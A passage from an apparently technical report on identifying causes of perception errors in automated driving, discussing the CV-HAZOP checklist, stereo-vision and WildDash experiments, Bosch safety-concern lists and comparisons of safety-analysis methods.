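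Covering every combination also produces entries of little practical use. For a light source that moves faster than expected, the checklist includes the Doppler shift, a change in the colour of light caused by motion. A car approaching at 50 m/s shifts the wavelength of its headlights by about one part in six million, which no car camera would detect. Many rows only refer to another row, and five of the first 131 contain the word "MISSING" in place of a meaning. The numbering runs past 1,100, so the count of 947 presumably excludes some of these rows.

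Entries can also overlap in their effects. When the team later searched some test images, it found eight separately numbered hazards that all produce overexposure. As with the dirty lens, this overlap helps the search, but it means the number of independent problems is smaller than 947, the number of entries.

### The stereo vision test

Zendel and colleagues tried out the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. An algorithm looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift, then

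distance = f × b / d.

With f = 1,000 pixels and b = 0.5 metres, an object 25 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the algorithm gets the shift wrong by two pixels, it places the object at 23 or 28 metres. At 50 metres the shift is only 10 pixels, and the same error places the object at 42 or 63 metres. Zendel and colleagues counted a pixel as wrong if its shift was off by more than two pixels.

Six computer vision experts, some of them new to the list, first went through its 947 entries. They judged that 289 applied to the task and 552 did not. They could not decide about the other 106 from existing test data. Some of the 552 would matter to a real car, but the team had simplified the task by using grey images and perfectly synchronised cameras, and by ignoring earlier frames.

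The experts then searched three public datasets for at least one example of each of the 289 hazards. Two were Middlebury datasets of indoor scenes, and the third was KITTI, the dataset of road scenes from the DENSO case study.

| | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs | 26 | 23 | 194 |
| Pairs in which the experts marked a hazard | 19 | 17 | 62 |
| Different hazards found | 34 | 57 | 76 |
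| Share of the 289 relevant hazards | 12% | 20% | 26% |

KITTI had the most hazards, including motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. Middlebury 2014 contained three quarters as many hazards in about an eighth as many image pairs, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to how many hazards it contains. Most of the hazards involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or objects hiding one another. All three datasets lacked many of the effects caused by several light sources together, by the medium (fog, for example) and by the sensor.

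Even if no hazard appeared in more than one dataset, the three together would contain only 34 + 57 + 76 = 167 of the 289, so at least 122 relevant hazards (42%) were absent from all of them. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the task covered both rooms and roads, and an indoor dataset would not be expected to include fog. Zendel and colleagues call the share of hazards found a measure of completeness. In this report's terms, it measures data coverage against the checklist, not the completeness of the checklist itself.

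### Do the hazards cause errors?

The next step was to see whether algorithms really do worse where the experts had marked a hazard. Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the datasets and compared the share of wrong pixels within four kinds of area, or mask:

- "shape", the outline that an expert drew around the hazard
- "box", a rectangle of the same size with the same centre
- "rand", the same rectangle in a random place
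- "all", the whole image apart from a strip on the left

The random rectangles serve as a control. If small areas gave higher error rates simply because they are small, the random ones would too.

The error rate was higher inside the outlines than in the whole image for every algorithm on every dataset, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23 and about 1.6 on average. The KITTI results were erratic because the laser scanner that measured the true distances provided values for only 46% of all pixels and 37% of those inside the outlines. Shiny, transparent and very dark surfaces cause trouble for laser scanners as well as for stereo algorithms, so the calculation probably missed some of the worst spots.

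In a longer version of the study, the team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether chance could explain the differences. This test makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. For each image pair, they calculated the difference between the results for two masks. They ranked the differences by size, gave each rank the sign of its difference, and added up the signed ranks to get W. If there are N differences and the masks have no effect, W should be close to zero, with a variance of N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6. Dividing W by the square root of this variance gives z. A z beyond ±1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

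Suppose the hazard area has more errors in eight of ten image pairs. If the two exceptions have the smallest differences, W is 55 − 2 × (1 + 2) = 49 and z is 49 / √385 = 2.5, which is significant. If they have the largest differences, W is 55 − 2 × (9 + 10) = 17 and z is only 0.9. The test result therefore depends on the size of the differences as well as how many go in each direction.

Across all algorithms combined, the random rectangles did not differ significantly from the whole image. The hazard areas were significantly harder than both, and the exact outlines were harder than the boxes. Only one algorithm, a 2014 method called cross-scale cost aggregation, showed no significant effect. Its results showed the same trend as the others, and on Middlebury 2014 its error rate was almost twice as high inside the outlines. With 98 image pairs containing a marked hazard, the test may have been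 too weak to detect a real effect.

This is good evidence that the marked areas are difficult, but weaker evidence for the checklist, because the experts who drew the outlines could see for themselves which parts of an image looked hard. The study had no second group of experts who marked difficult areas without the list, so we can't tell how much the checklist contributed beyond the experts' own judgment.

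### Later datasets and learned models

All six algorithms were designed by hand between 1998 and 2014, and none was a neural network. A method that compares small patches of two images cannot tell one patch of a blank white wall from another. A network might do better, because it can learn that walls are usually flat. The 2015 error ratios should therefore not be applied to modern perception.

The same group first continued the stereo work in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017). They made a version of the checklist for stereo vision and replaced general entries with situations to look for. For instance, the entry about mirrors that create false light sources became a candle on a table with a large mirror directly behind it. They applied the list to five groups of datasets and ran nine algorithms. Frames with hazards again tended to be the difficult ones,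 and the datasets still lacked many of the test cases on the list.

Searching for hazards by hand is slow, and some never turn up. The tool *UnrealStereo* (2016) avoids both problems by generating the scenes on a computer. According to the paper, researchers can vary the hazardous factors as they like, and the software marks the affected regions automatically. However, simulation can produce only the hazards that somebody has decided to program.

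In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues carried out another risk analysis, this time for road scenes, and built a test dataset from it. The task was segmentation, in which software assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) reports that the first version had 70 validation images and 156 test images, in ten groups such as blur, lens distortion and interference from the windscreen. Some test images are so distorted or so unlike driving scenes that a model also gets credit for answering "void", meaning it recognises nothing.

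The benchmark's website, WildDash, shows how much each hazard lowers the scores of learned models. It sorts images by whether a hazard is absent, slight or severe, and calculates

impact = min(slight, severe) / max(absent, slight) − 1,

where each word stands for the model's score on those images. If a model scores 50 without rain, 45 in light rain and 30 in heavy rain, the impact is 30/50 − 1 = −40%. For three learned models, interference from the windscreen had an impact of −33% to −39%, particles −22% to −42%, underexposure −20% to −28% and overexposure −7% to −15%.

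The formula exaggerates small effects because it compares the worse of two scores with the better of two. A model that scores 40 without a hazard, 42 with a slight one and 41 with a severe one does better on the hazard images, but its impact is 41/42 − 1 = −2.4%. An impact of a few per cent may therefore be noise. Drops of 30% or more are too large to explain this way, although images with a dirty windscreen may also differ from the rest in other ways.

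Learned models are thus still vulnerable to several of the hazards that the group had derived from its model of light. Zendel (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found that adding images from a larger second version, WildDash 2, to the training data improved results on visually difficult scenes. However, overall scores can improve more than robustness to hazards. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) presents a model with the best ordinary segmentation score on WildDash 2 at the time, but only slightly better robustness to common hazards.

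### What the list leaves out

All these tests look in images for hazards already on the list, so they can show that a listed hazard is real but cannot reveal a missing one. They also cover only part of the list. The 2015 experiment involved at most 167 of the 947 entries and measured their average effect rather than the effect of each one.

The list covers Czarnecki and Salay's seven sources unevenly. Four of its seven locations belong to the scene (F3) and two to the sensor (F4). The remaining one, the algorithm, overlaps with model uncertainty (F6), but the losses Zendel and colleagues mention there are the kind found in hand-written software, such as rounding errors. No location covers the definition of a concept (F1), the choice of development data (F2) or the labels (F5).

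The gap follows from the model of information flow, because Zendel and colleagues start by assuming that every interpretation needed for the task is already given. Someone who makes this assumption will not ask whether a person with one foot on a scooter is a pedestrian. Training data come up in passing in one checklist entry, where moving a light source will lower the detection rate of an algorithm trained on old scenes. But the guide word in that entry applies to the light source, and nothing prompts the analyst to ask how the old scenes were collected.

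An analyst could probably reach five of the scooter catalogue's twelve concerns through the locations: the hidden scooter, the narrow steering column, the motion blur, the poorly calibrated camera and the new kinds of vehicle (by applying "other than" to an object). The other seven are about definitions, data, labels and training. Reaching them would require adding locations to the model. An eighteenth guide word would add 52 combinations, but all of them would be about light, cameras and the algorithm.

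### Guide words for what perception gets wrong

Molloy and McDermid apply guide words at the other end of the process, to the description of the world that perception passes to the planning software. They keep most of the standard words but give them new meanings. "No" means that the system fails to identify something relevant, "as well as" means that it identifies something that is not there, and "other than" means that it puts an object in the wrong class. They drop "before" and "after", and add "intermittent" for objects that appear and disappear from one image to the next.

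Most of the examples come from real systems. A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another mistook the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). The crash in Tempe illustrates two of the guide words, because the system recognised the danger too late and classified the woman intermittently.

The analysis assumes that engineers have already identified the hazards for the vehicle as a whole. Analysts then go through driving scenarios and record each deviation with its consequences, its possible causes and any safety requirement that follows. For a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, applying "reverse" to that distance gives a negative number. This is physically impossible, so the requirement is to detect and reject such values. Molloy and McDermid justify recording even a requirement that may seem obvious by citing a medical device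 that caused two deaths partly because it did not react to impossible values. They respond to the general objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway by noting that the problems keep turning up in cars on the road.

This method works well for listing wrong outputs, which come in only a few kinds. Molloy and McDermid note that "no", "less" and "part of" overlap, and that experience might reduce several of the guide words to false alarms and misses. The method helps less with finding causes. An analyst who has written "pedestrian not identified" still has to think of the unclear labelling guide without help from the guide words, because they apply to the output and not to the labels.

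### Adding the development process

Qi and colleagues fill part of this gap by defining elements for the development process. They divide a system into three levels and carry out a HAZOP on each. The system level covers users, hardware and data transmission. The machine-learning lifecycle level includes data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings and deployment. The inner level covers the parts of the network. They add the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

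In the example, an underwater vehicle has to find a dock with a camera and a neural network. At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic path because the current carries the vehicle off, and one cause is that the sensor sends no data. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" leads to low accuracy. The cause is human error in labelling, and the remedies include a sanity check on the labels. An attack on data collection leads to poisoned training data.

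The analysis now covers the labels (F5) and also the data (F2), at least as something to collect. Concept definitions (F1) still do not have an element of their own, although Qi and colleagues use the guide word "part of" for incomplete definitions, such as images for which nobody has defined a label. The entries also lack detail. "People make mistakes in labelling" does little more than name the source, whereas the scooter catalogue describes a particular flaw in which annotators accept a network's proposed boxes.

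Qi and colleagues try to link the levels through shared guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level might explain "no action" at another. They concede that this works only in the ideal case, because experts may choose different guide words for the same cause.

### Asking a language model

A language model is an obvious candidate for this work because it can go through hundreds of combinations without fatigue. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar et al., 2026) presents RoboULM, a tool that prompts a model with a taxonomy of uncertainty. An engineer supplies the robot's requirements and asks a question, such as where uncertainty could come from. The model must classify its answer along twelve dimensions, including whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic, when it arises and how far it spreads. The engineer can then score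 parts of the answer, give an example from experience or point to an entry in the taxonomy, and the model tries again.

Sixteen practitioners tried the tool for 40 minutes each on four kinds of robot, including a ship and a robot that takes laptops apart. On a scale up to 5, they gave the structured prompts an average of 4.25 but refinement with the taxonomy only 3.38, the lowest score for any feature. Sartaj and colleagues report that the model sometimes explained the taxonomy instead of improving its answer, and that participants had trouble choosing the right entry. Participants used examples from experience least often because they struggled to recall any, which is one reason a list drawn from memory may have gaps.

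These scores measure whether people liked the tool, not how many uncertainties it found or missed. The design is also somewhat circular, because the taxonomy comes partly from earlier answers by language models, which practitioners had reviewed. A model that follows the taxonomy may repeat ideas that models already tend to produce.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on a related task. It gave nine language models driving situations from 3,000 industrial hazard analyses, all involving a car that accelerates when it should not, and asked them to describe the hazard and rate the risk under ISO 26262. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for describing the chain of events leading to the hazard. They often left out important details of the situation. Their risk ratings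 were also poor, and asking them to reason step by step raised the share of risky cases they rated as needing no special safety measures from 14.9% to 41.0%.

Wu and colleagues told the models what had gone wrong with the car, so their test does not show how well a model can find causes of perception error, and newer models may do better. The test does suggest that a language model could serve as an extra contributor to a HAZOP, while people who know the car trace the consequences and judge the risk. This is reasonable because a single contributor's interpretation is enough to put a hazard up for discussion, and a poor suggestion takes up a few minutes of the others' time.

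## Comparing the seven sources with two lists drawn up by experts

One way to check the seven sources is to compare them with lists that specialists compiled without using them. Engineers at Bosch produced two such lists, the nine concerns of Willers and colleagues and the fourteen of Abrecht and colleagues. Neither paper cites the 2018 paper by Czarnecki and Salay, so any agreement with the seven sources is unlikely to come from direct copying, though ideas in a small field also spread through talks and joint projects.

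### From nine concerns to fourteen

Willers and colleagues do not describe how they found their safety concerns. They present the concerns as a concise, technical list, and thank their partners in a German research project on safe AI and two people who reviewed the work.

| Concern in 2020 | What can go wrong | In the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| The data are a poor approximation of the real world | The car meets situations that the development data represent badly | Four concerns: limits on specifying the ODD, gaps in covering it, data biases and domain mismatch |
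| Shift over time | New kinds of vehicle appear after training | Unchanged |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Engineers cannot explain how the network reaches its output | Unchanged |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Test drives are too short to capture these situations by chance | Unchanged |
| Unreliable confidence information | The network is confident about wrong answers | Wider: any difficulty in quantifying uncertainty |
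| Brittleness | Small changes to the input change the output | Unchanged |
| Poor separation of test and training data | The test score is too good | Unchanged, but with the name "leakage" |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both training and testing | Unchanged |
| Metrics that ignore safety | An average counts harmless and dangerous errors alike | Wider: any evaluation that ignores safety |
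| (none) | Choices made in building the model have side effects | New |
| (none) | Intention, specification and implementation diverge | New |

The 2020 list also includes ten kinds of countermeasure, which the seven sources lack. Willers and colleagues match five countermeasures to brittleness but only one each to leakage (rules for dividing up the data), labelling (labelling guidelines) and metrics (metrics that take safety into account). These three take fairly little effort to apply once somebody has thought of the problem.

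By 2024, the partners in the German project had structured a safety argument around the nine concerns and developed countermeasures for them. Abrecht and colleagues drew on engineers' feedback when they revised the list. This is an advantage over the seven sources, which had no comparable trial, because people who have tried to work with a list know which entries were too vague to act on.

Abrecht and colleagues also have good reasons to call their approach systematic. They give concerns a fixed place in the ISO 21448 chain of causes, which keeps countermeasures such as monitoring off the list. They compare their concerns with several other published lists and account for every change since 2020. Their four groups also separate problems specific to deep learning (in the data and the network) from problems of any driving component (in the open world and evaluation).

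The four groups do not provide a rule for generating the concerns within them. Another team could sort its own concerns into the groups, but it could not repeat the procedure to check whether it produced the same fourteen. The groups could still prompt a team to look for more concerns, for example if it had found only one in the evaluation group.

Other expert lists are harder to compare with the seven sources. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) observe that the field still has no common taxonomy of neural network limitations. They use five from an earlier paper: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Most of these are missing properties, and each can have several causes. For example, a detector may generalise badly because of sparse data, wrong labels or an unsuitable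 network. Abrecht and colleagues look for the causes of such limitations, so their list is better to compare with F1 to F7.

### Placing the fourteen concerns

Neither Bosch paper relates its concerns to the seven sources, so the placements in this table are an interpretation. A reader could reasonably place several of the concerns differently.

| Concern in 2024 | Closest source | Fit |
|---|---|---|
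| **Open world** | | |
| Limits on specifying the ODD | F1 and F2 | Partial |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | F2 | Clear |
| Shift over time | F7 | Clear |
| **Data** | | |
| Leakage between training and test data | F2, if any | Poor |
| Insufficient labelling quality | F5 | Clear |
| Data biases | F2 | Clear |
| Domain mismatch | F7 | Clear |
| **Network** | | |
| Choices made in building the model | F6 | Clear |
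| Difficulty in quantifying uncertainty | F6 | Doubtful |
| Brittleness | F6 | Clear |
| Incomprehensibility | F6 | Doubtful |
| **Evaluation** | | |
| Divergence of intention, specification and implementation | F1 and F6 | Partial |
| Evaluation that ignores safety | None | Poor |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases | F2 | Partial |

Seven concerns fit clearly, some almost word for word. For domain mismatch, Abrecht and colleagues mention development data from a different camera, and Czarnecki and Salay give a camera with different calibration as an example of F7. Data biases, such as few wheelchair users in the dataset, belong to F2 because F2 covers situations that are too rare as well as missing ones.

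Brittleness belongs to F6 because the weakness lies in what the network has learned. In one example that Abrecht and colleagues cite, researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network detected a person. A human viewer still sees a monkey in the altered picture, so the error is attributed to the network rather than to the scene (F3). The same reasoning applies to light rain or sensor noise that would not mislead a person.

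The difficulty of specifying the ODD fits the seven sources only partly. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a description of an intersection can list lanes and traffic lights, then weather and lighting, then colours and textures, without ever being complete. F1 concerns definitions that people can interpret differently, but a clear definition can still be incomplete. F2 compares the data with the specified ODD, so a calculated coverage figure does not reflect what the specification omits. The field tests that Czarnecki and Salay call for would reveal some of these omissions.

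The divergence of intention, specification and implementation comprises several problems. If two people understand "pedestrian" differently, the specification may not express what one of them intended, which is F1. Two networks can also get the same score in training and have quite different weaknesses, because the data and the training objective do not fully determine what a network learns, and this belongs to F6. Abrecht and colleagues add that tests can't reveal every unwanted property, which is a problem of evaluation.

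Rare cases fit F2 when the data contain too few of them. But the concern is that nobody knows how good the predictions are in such cases, and a rare case is not always difficult. A detector may easily find a person in a carnival costume even though no costume appeared in training.

### Concerns about judging a detector

The remaining four concerns have more to do with how engineers judge a detector than with what makes it err.

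Leakage is the plainest example. The invented scooter team had 20,000 images from 500 drives, 40 from each. Suppose it assigns each image at random, with an 80% chance of going into training and a 20% chance of going into testing. The probability that all 40 images from one drive land on the same side is

0.8⁴⁰ + 0.2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.013%.

Almost every drive would therefore supply both training and test images, many of them nearly identical. If the detector misses 2% of riders on drives it has trained on and 10% on new ones, the test will show a miss rate of about 2%, but the detector will still miss 10% of riders in customers' cars. Assigning each drive entirely to either training or testing avoids this problem. Abrecht and colleagues mention Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes that assigns whole cities in this way.

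The team would not have learned about this leakage from any of the twelve concerns in the scooter catalogue. F2 comes closest because it covers test data as well as training data, but a test set can contain every kind of situation and still share drives with the training set. An analyst who asked what could be "wrong" with the test data might have thought of leakage. The engineers at Bosch had it on their list from the start, presumably because they had run into it in their work.

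Leakage can also occur when developers test successive versions on the same data. Abrecht and colleagues cite research in which this did not necessarily lead people to choose the wrong model, although it could make the performance estimate unreliable. This supports treating leakage mainly as a problem in judging performance.

Metrics that ignore safety are a less pure case. Suppose a team tests two detectors on 100 pedestrians near the car and 100 far away.

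| | Near pedestrians missed | Far pedestrians missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2 | 20 | 11% |
| Detector B | 6 | 10 | 8% |

A team that looks only at the overall rate will choose B, which misses three times as many of the pedestrians who matter most. The metric therefore affects how the car behaves on the road. An analyst could stretch F6 to cover this by treating the choice between detectors as part of the training procedure, but nothing in the description of F6 would prompt them to question the metric.

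Ordinary metrics count harmless misses, which can make a detector look less safe than it is, but Willers and colleagues go too far in writing that this is inevitable. Abrecht and colleagues note that a test set full of large, unobstructed objects gives an unreliable picture of performance on the road, and that picture will usually be too favourable.

There is a better case for counting incomprehensibility as a source, because engineers who could understand a network would be less uncertain about what it has learned (F6). But incomprehensibility makes mistakes harder to trace without causing them, and Willers and colleagues accordingly object that it obstructs standard safety methods such as fault tree analysis.

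Two later papers also treat opacity as an indirect problem. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls the lack of explainability an exacerbating factor, meaning that it makes safety measures less effective. It limits the analysis of causes and the software checks on a network's output. Pavlitska and colleagues regard opacity as not directly hazardous, but warn that it limits safety validation and could help an attacker cause errors that nobody traces.

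The hardest concern to place is poor confidence estimates. For Czarnecki and Salay, a network's confidence is a gauge of model uncertainty, so a bad estimate is a faulty gauge and not a source of error. In a car, however, other software may act on the reading. Suppose a radar gives a probability of 90% that a pedestrian is ahead, while the camera's network gives 1%. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the sensors err independently, the software can multiply the odds:

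(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.09, or a probability of about 8%.

If a well-calibrated network would have given 20% for the same image, the result would be

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 2.25, or a probability of about 69%.

A car that brakes at 50% would brake only in the second case, although the camera's network gives "no pedestrian" the higher confidence in both. Burton takes this view and lists unreliable confidence values among the weaknesses that lead to wrong classifications. The concern therefore belongs under F6 when the car uses the estimates and under evaluation when only the engineers do. It is common enough for the car to use them that a team deriving concerns from F6 should ask explicitly whether theirs does.

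A framework built on sources can also include problems of judgement. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) starts from uncertainty in the environment, the observations and the technical system, which together overlap largely with the seven sources. It adds assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence that the safety argument and its evidence are complete and valid. Leakage, unsuitable metrics and opacity all fit in this category.

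Czarnecki and Salay touch on evaluation when they remark on the quality of test sets. But their diagram traces information from the world to the car's estimate, which leaves no separate place for evaluation. A different diagram could include it.

### Scenes and sensors

Five of the seven sources correspond at least partly to a concern in the two lists. Situation uncertainty (F3) and sensor properties (F4) have no concern of their own. No entry in either list is about pedestrians hidden from view or cameras whose resolution is too low.

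The engineers at Bosch were well aware of such problems and mention them under other headings:

- Willers and colleagues mention motion blur under confidence, and the position of sensors under data.
- Abrecht and colleagues mention ageing sensors under shift over time, sensor noise under brittleness, and a strongly occluded pedestrian under rare cases.

The gap most likely exists because Abrecht and colleagues restrict their concerns to the neural network and assume that the car's set of sensors stays the same. Failing to detect a child hidden behind a van is not a flaw in the network, since no amount of training would make the child visible. Under ISO 21448, too short a range is a weakness of the camera itself, and the people responsible for the camera would have to list it.

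Two other lists support this explanation. The CV-HAZOP checklist has the opposite gap, since it covers scenes and sensors but not definitions, data collection or labels. Deriving a list from a model evidently does not prevent a narrow scope. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer and colleagues collected 24 root causes of AI risk from the literature. Their only hardware entry concerns computing power. They wanted a list for AI in general and tried it out on a system that detects faults in power grids, where a camera's resolution would be irrelevant.

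Scope only partly explains what the list leaves out, though. Abrecht and colleagues say that their open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of a driving system. If the endless variety of the ODD can count as a concern even though it lies outside the network, so could the fact that people in the street can be hidden from view. The definition alone does not determine which of these to include, so including only the first was a choice. An analyst working from a diagram that contains the scene and the sensor would at least have had to record that choice.

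A team that adopts the fourteen concerns may miss problems that don't clearly belong to either the network or the camera. Nine of the twelve scooter concerns would fit naturally in the Bosch list. The other three are the parked car that hides the scooter, the steering column that is less than two pixels wide, and the long exposures that blur riders at night. The team might still think of blur under brittleness and of hidden scooters under rare cases. The list is less likely to lead them to the steering column, because a network can miss such a small detail without being brittle or badly trained. The camera team might not think of it either, since a camera that is sharp enough for pedestrians may seem sharp enough for everything. This comparison favours the seven sources because the scooter catalogue was derived from them.

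### The revision as a test in hindsight

The Bosch engineers took four years and a good deal of feedback to expand their list from nine concerns to fourteen. Czarnecki and Salay had published their sources before the first list appeared, so we can ask whether a team working from them in 2020 would already have found the concerns the engineers added in 2024.

The seven sources partly foreshadow the two wholly new concerns. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the 2020 list had treated the training process as a black box. They now ask developers to justify their choice of training data, loss function and architecture. F6 already included the type of model, the training data and the training procedure, so a team that worked through it would have had to examine the training process. F1 at least partly foreshadows the divergence of intention and specification, and F6 the divergence of specification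 and implementation.

Part of the reorganisation also matches a distinction already present in the seven sources. The 2020 list had one concern about unrepresentative data, which covered both gaps in the dataset and differences between the sensors used in development and on the road. The 2024 list separates the two, as F2 and F7 did in 2018.

The sources might have saved the experts some time on model-building, but a team that relied on the sources alone could have missed two evaluation concerns, leakage and unsuitable metrics, and trusted a bad test. Both concerns were on the Bosch list in 2020.

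All this is weak evidence, for several reasons. The number of new concerns is tiny. Ten of the fourteen concerns fit a source at least partly, so if one picked two of the fourteen at random, both would fit with a probability of

10/14 × 9/13 = 49%.

If the two doubtful placements count as fits, the figure rises to 73%. A result that would occur by chance at least half the time provides little evidence about the sources' predictive power.

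Hindsight also makes the match look better. "Model uncertainty" is broad enough to cover almost anything that goes wrong with a network, so anyone who has read a paper about loss functions can easily place the loss function under it. Nobody in 2020 wrote down which concerns they would derive from F6, and someone who had tried might have stopped at "the network may be too small".

Schnitzer and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, filled the same gap with a concern about model building before the revised Bosch list came out. They searched the literature across several industries and in 2023 published a list of 24 hazards, which includes poor model design choices and an inadequate specification of the ODD. They also kept leakage, which they call inappropriate data splitting. In their later train study, they describe the list as an expansion of the nine concerns. The omission in 2020 was a weakness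 of one short list, and experts repaired it without a model of perception.

Finally, the test uses the experts' additions as its standard. Two of the four people who wrote the 2024 paper also wrote the 2020 one, and they added what they and their colleagues had come to consider important. A cause that everyone at Bosch overlooked in both years would not appear in this comparison, even if the seven sources lead to it.

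### When overlap matters

Several of the fourteen concerns overlap. For example, fog missing from the training data is both a gap in coverage and a domain mismatch. Abrecht and colleagues consider this overlap harmless because a countermeasure for the shared part helps with every concern that contains it. They prefer two entries to one broad entry that hides a difference, so they list two kinds of shift separately.

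If the team asks of each entry whether it has a countermeasure, a duplicate entry gets the same answer twice and only adds paperwork. But the team also has to check how much of each concern the countermeasure covers. A drift detector that detects both kinds of shift, for instance, doesn't recalibrate a camera or train the network on a new vehicle, so a team that ticks off both concerns after installing one has dealt only with what they share.

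As with the dirty lens, overlap makes counts misleading. Of the five concerns added when the list grew from nine to fourteen, only two are wholly new, and the other three come from dividing up one old entry. The 24 hazards from Siemens are even less suitable for comparing counts, because Schnitzer and colleagues include privacy and documentation, which the Bosch lists do not set out to cover, and divide some matters more finely. For example, they list three separate hazards for data drift (a change in the inputs), concept drift (a change in how inputs relate to outputs), and unexpected differences between test data and operational data. Willers and colleagues cover roughly the same ground with two broader entries.

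Dividing entries also distorts percentages. Of the nine concerns in 2020, five fit one of the seven sources at least partly, or 56%. Replacing the concern about unrepresentative data with its four successors, all of which fit, raises the share to 8 of 12, or 67%, even though the seven sources haven't changed. Adding the two new concerns brings it to 10 of 14, or 71%. More than two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore comes from how the Bosch engineers divided a single entry. The share would have fallen if they had instead divided leakage, which fits none of the sources, into four kinds.

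The same caution applies to any statistical estimate of the concerns that two lists both missed, because such estimates depend on how many entries the lists share. The people comparing the lists have to agree on how finely to divide the concerns before counting them, and should do so before they know which division favours which list.

Double entries are most serious when a team adds up risks. Suppose 0.5% of a detector's outputs are wrong because its training data contain no fog. If the team records 0.5% under coverage and another 0.5% under domain mismatch, these errors will appear to account for 1% of all outputs in the total. Overstating the risk can also mislead the team later. If it collects foggy images and crosses out both entries, it will believe it has removed twice as many errors as it has.

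## Measuring whether a derived catalogue misses less

Comparing the seven sources with the Bosch lists shows where they differ, but not how much all of them miss. Calculating a catalogue's coverage would require the full set of real causes, which nobody has. Any test of whether derivation works better must therefore rely on indirect evidence, most of which is easy to misread.

### Why a longer list may not be better

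The obvious thing to compare is length. Suppose a detector has 20 real causes of error and a team has found ten of them, so its coverage is 50%. The team then divides each of its ten causes into three. It now has 30 entries but has learned nothing. On the finer scale, its coverage appears to be

30 / (30 + 10) = 75%,

because the ten causes that the team missed are still whole. People can divide only what they have found, so finer division can flatter a list even when somebody knows all the real causes. For this reason, the 947 entries of CV-HAZOP cannot be set against the fourteen from Bosch.

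Measuring only coverage rewards adding bad entries to a catalogue. If a team listed every conceivable cause, the list would have complete coverage but be useless, because the team would not know where to start. A fair measure therefore has to count both the entries that match no real cause and the real causes that match no entry.

A direct comparison would have one group derive a catalogue, another collect one for the same detector, and a third check both against errors that turned up later. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for machine perception. Abrecht and colleagues say their main motivation is to structure the problem, which a catalogue can do well even if it has gaps. They want people who develop countermeasures to be able to state which concerns each countermeasure addresses and to what extent.

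### Experiments with other safety methods

The nearest experiments come from other kinds of safety analysis. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three methods for finding the safety requirements for a system's software. Two were fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis, which Zendel and colleagues had considered before they chose HAZOP. The third was a newer method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts treat the system as a set of control loops and look for ways each command could become unsafe, even if nothing has broken.

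Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system. The groups had two hours of training and two hours for each task, and at the end each group agreed on a single list.

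| | Fault tree analysis | Failure modes and effects analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall": requirements found, as a share of those found with all three methods | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in recall are statistically significant. Extra time probably does not explain them, since the groups took 32% longer with STPA than with fault trees but found 92% more requirements.

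The recall figures add up to exactly 100%, though, which is a problem. A requirement found by two groups should count towards the recall of both, so any overlap would push the sum above 100%. Either no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, "recall" is only each method's share of all the entries, so it compares the lengths of the lists.

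The figures for types of requirement do not have this problem, but part of the classification comes from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may favour the kinds of flaw that STPA looks for. The comparison also uses only nine lists, three for each method, from students who rated their own experience in safety analysis as low.

Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that a team's model of the system affects what it finds. It does not show that having a model is better than having none, because every group had one. The earlier work that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner review has the same limitation. Two research groups compared different kinds of fault tree, with 7 to 27 participants in each experiment. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aerospace process on an aircraft's wheel brakes, and found that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, especially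 in software, human factors and operations. That was a case study by the method's own developer, and the standard process is also highly structured.

A fair test of derivation would need a group that works from experience alone. It would also need a group that starts from a published list, because engineers who use a collected catalogue already have a list of concerns when they begin.

### The car that would not start

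Without a measure of coverage, people have to judge a catalogue's completeness by looking at it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people can do this, using a chart of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full chart had six main branches, including the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of 100 hypothetical starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a pruned chart, with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers warned all the students that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

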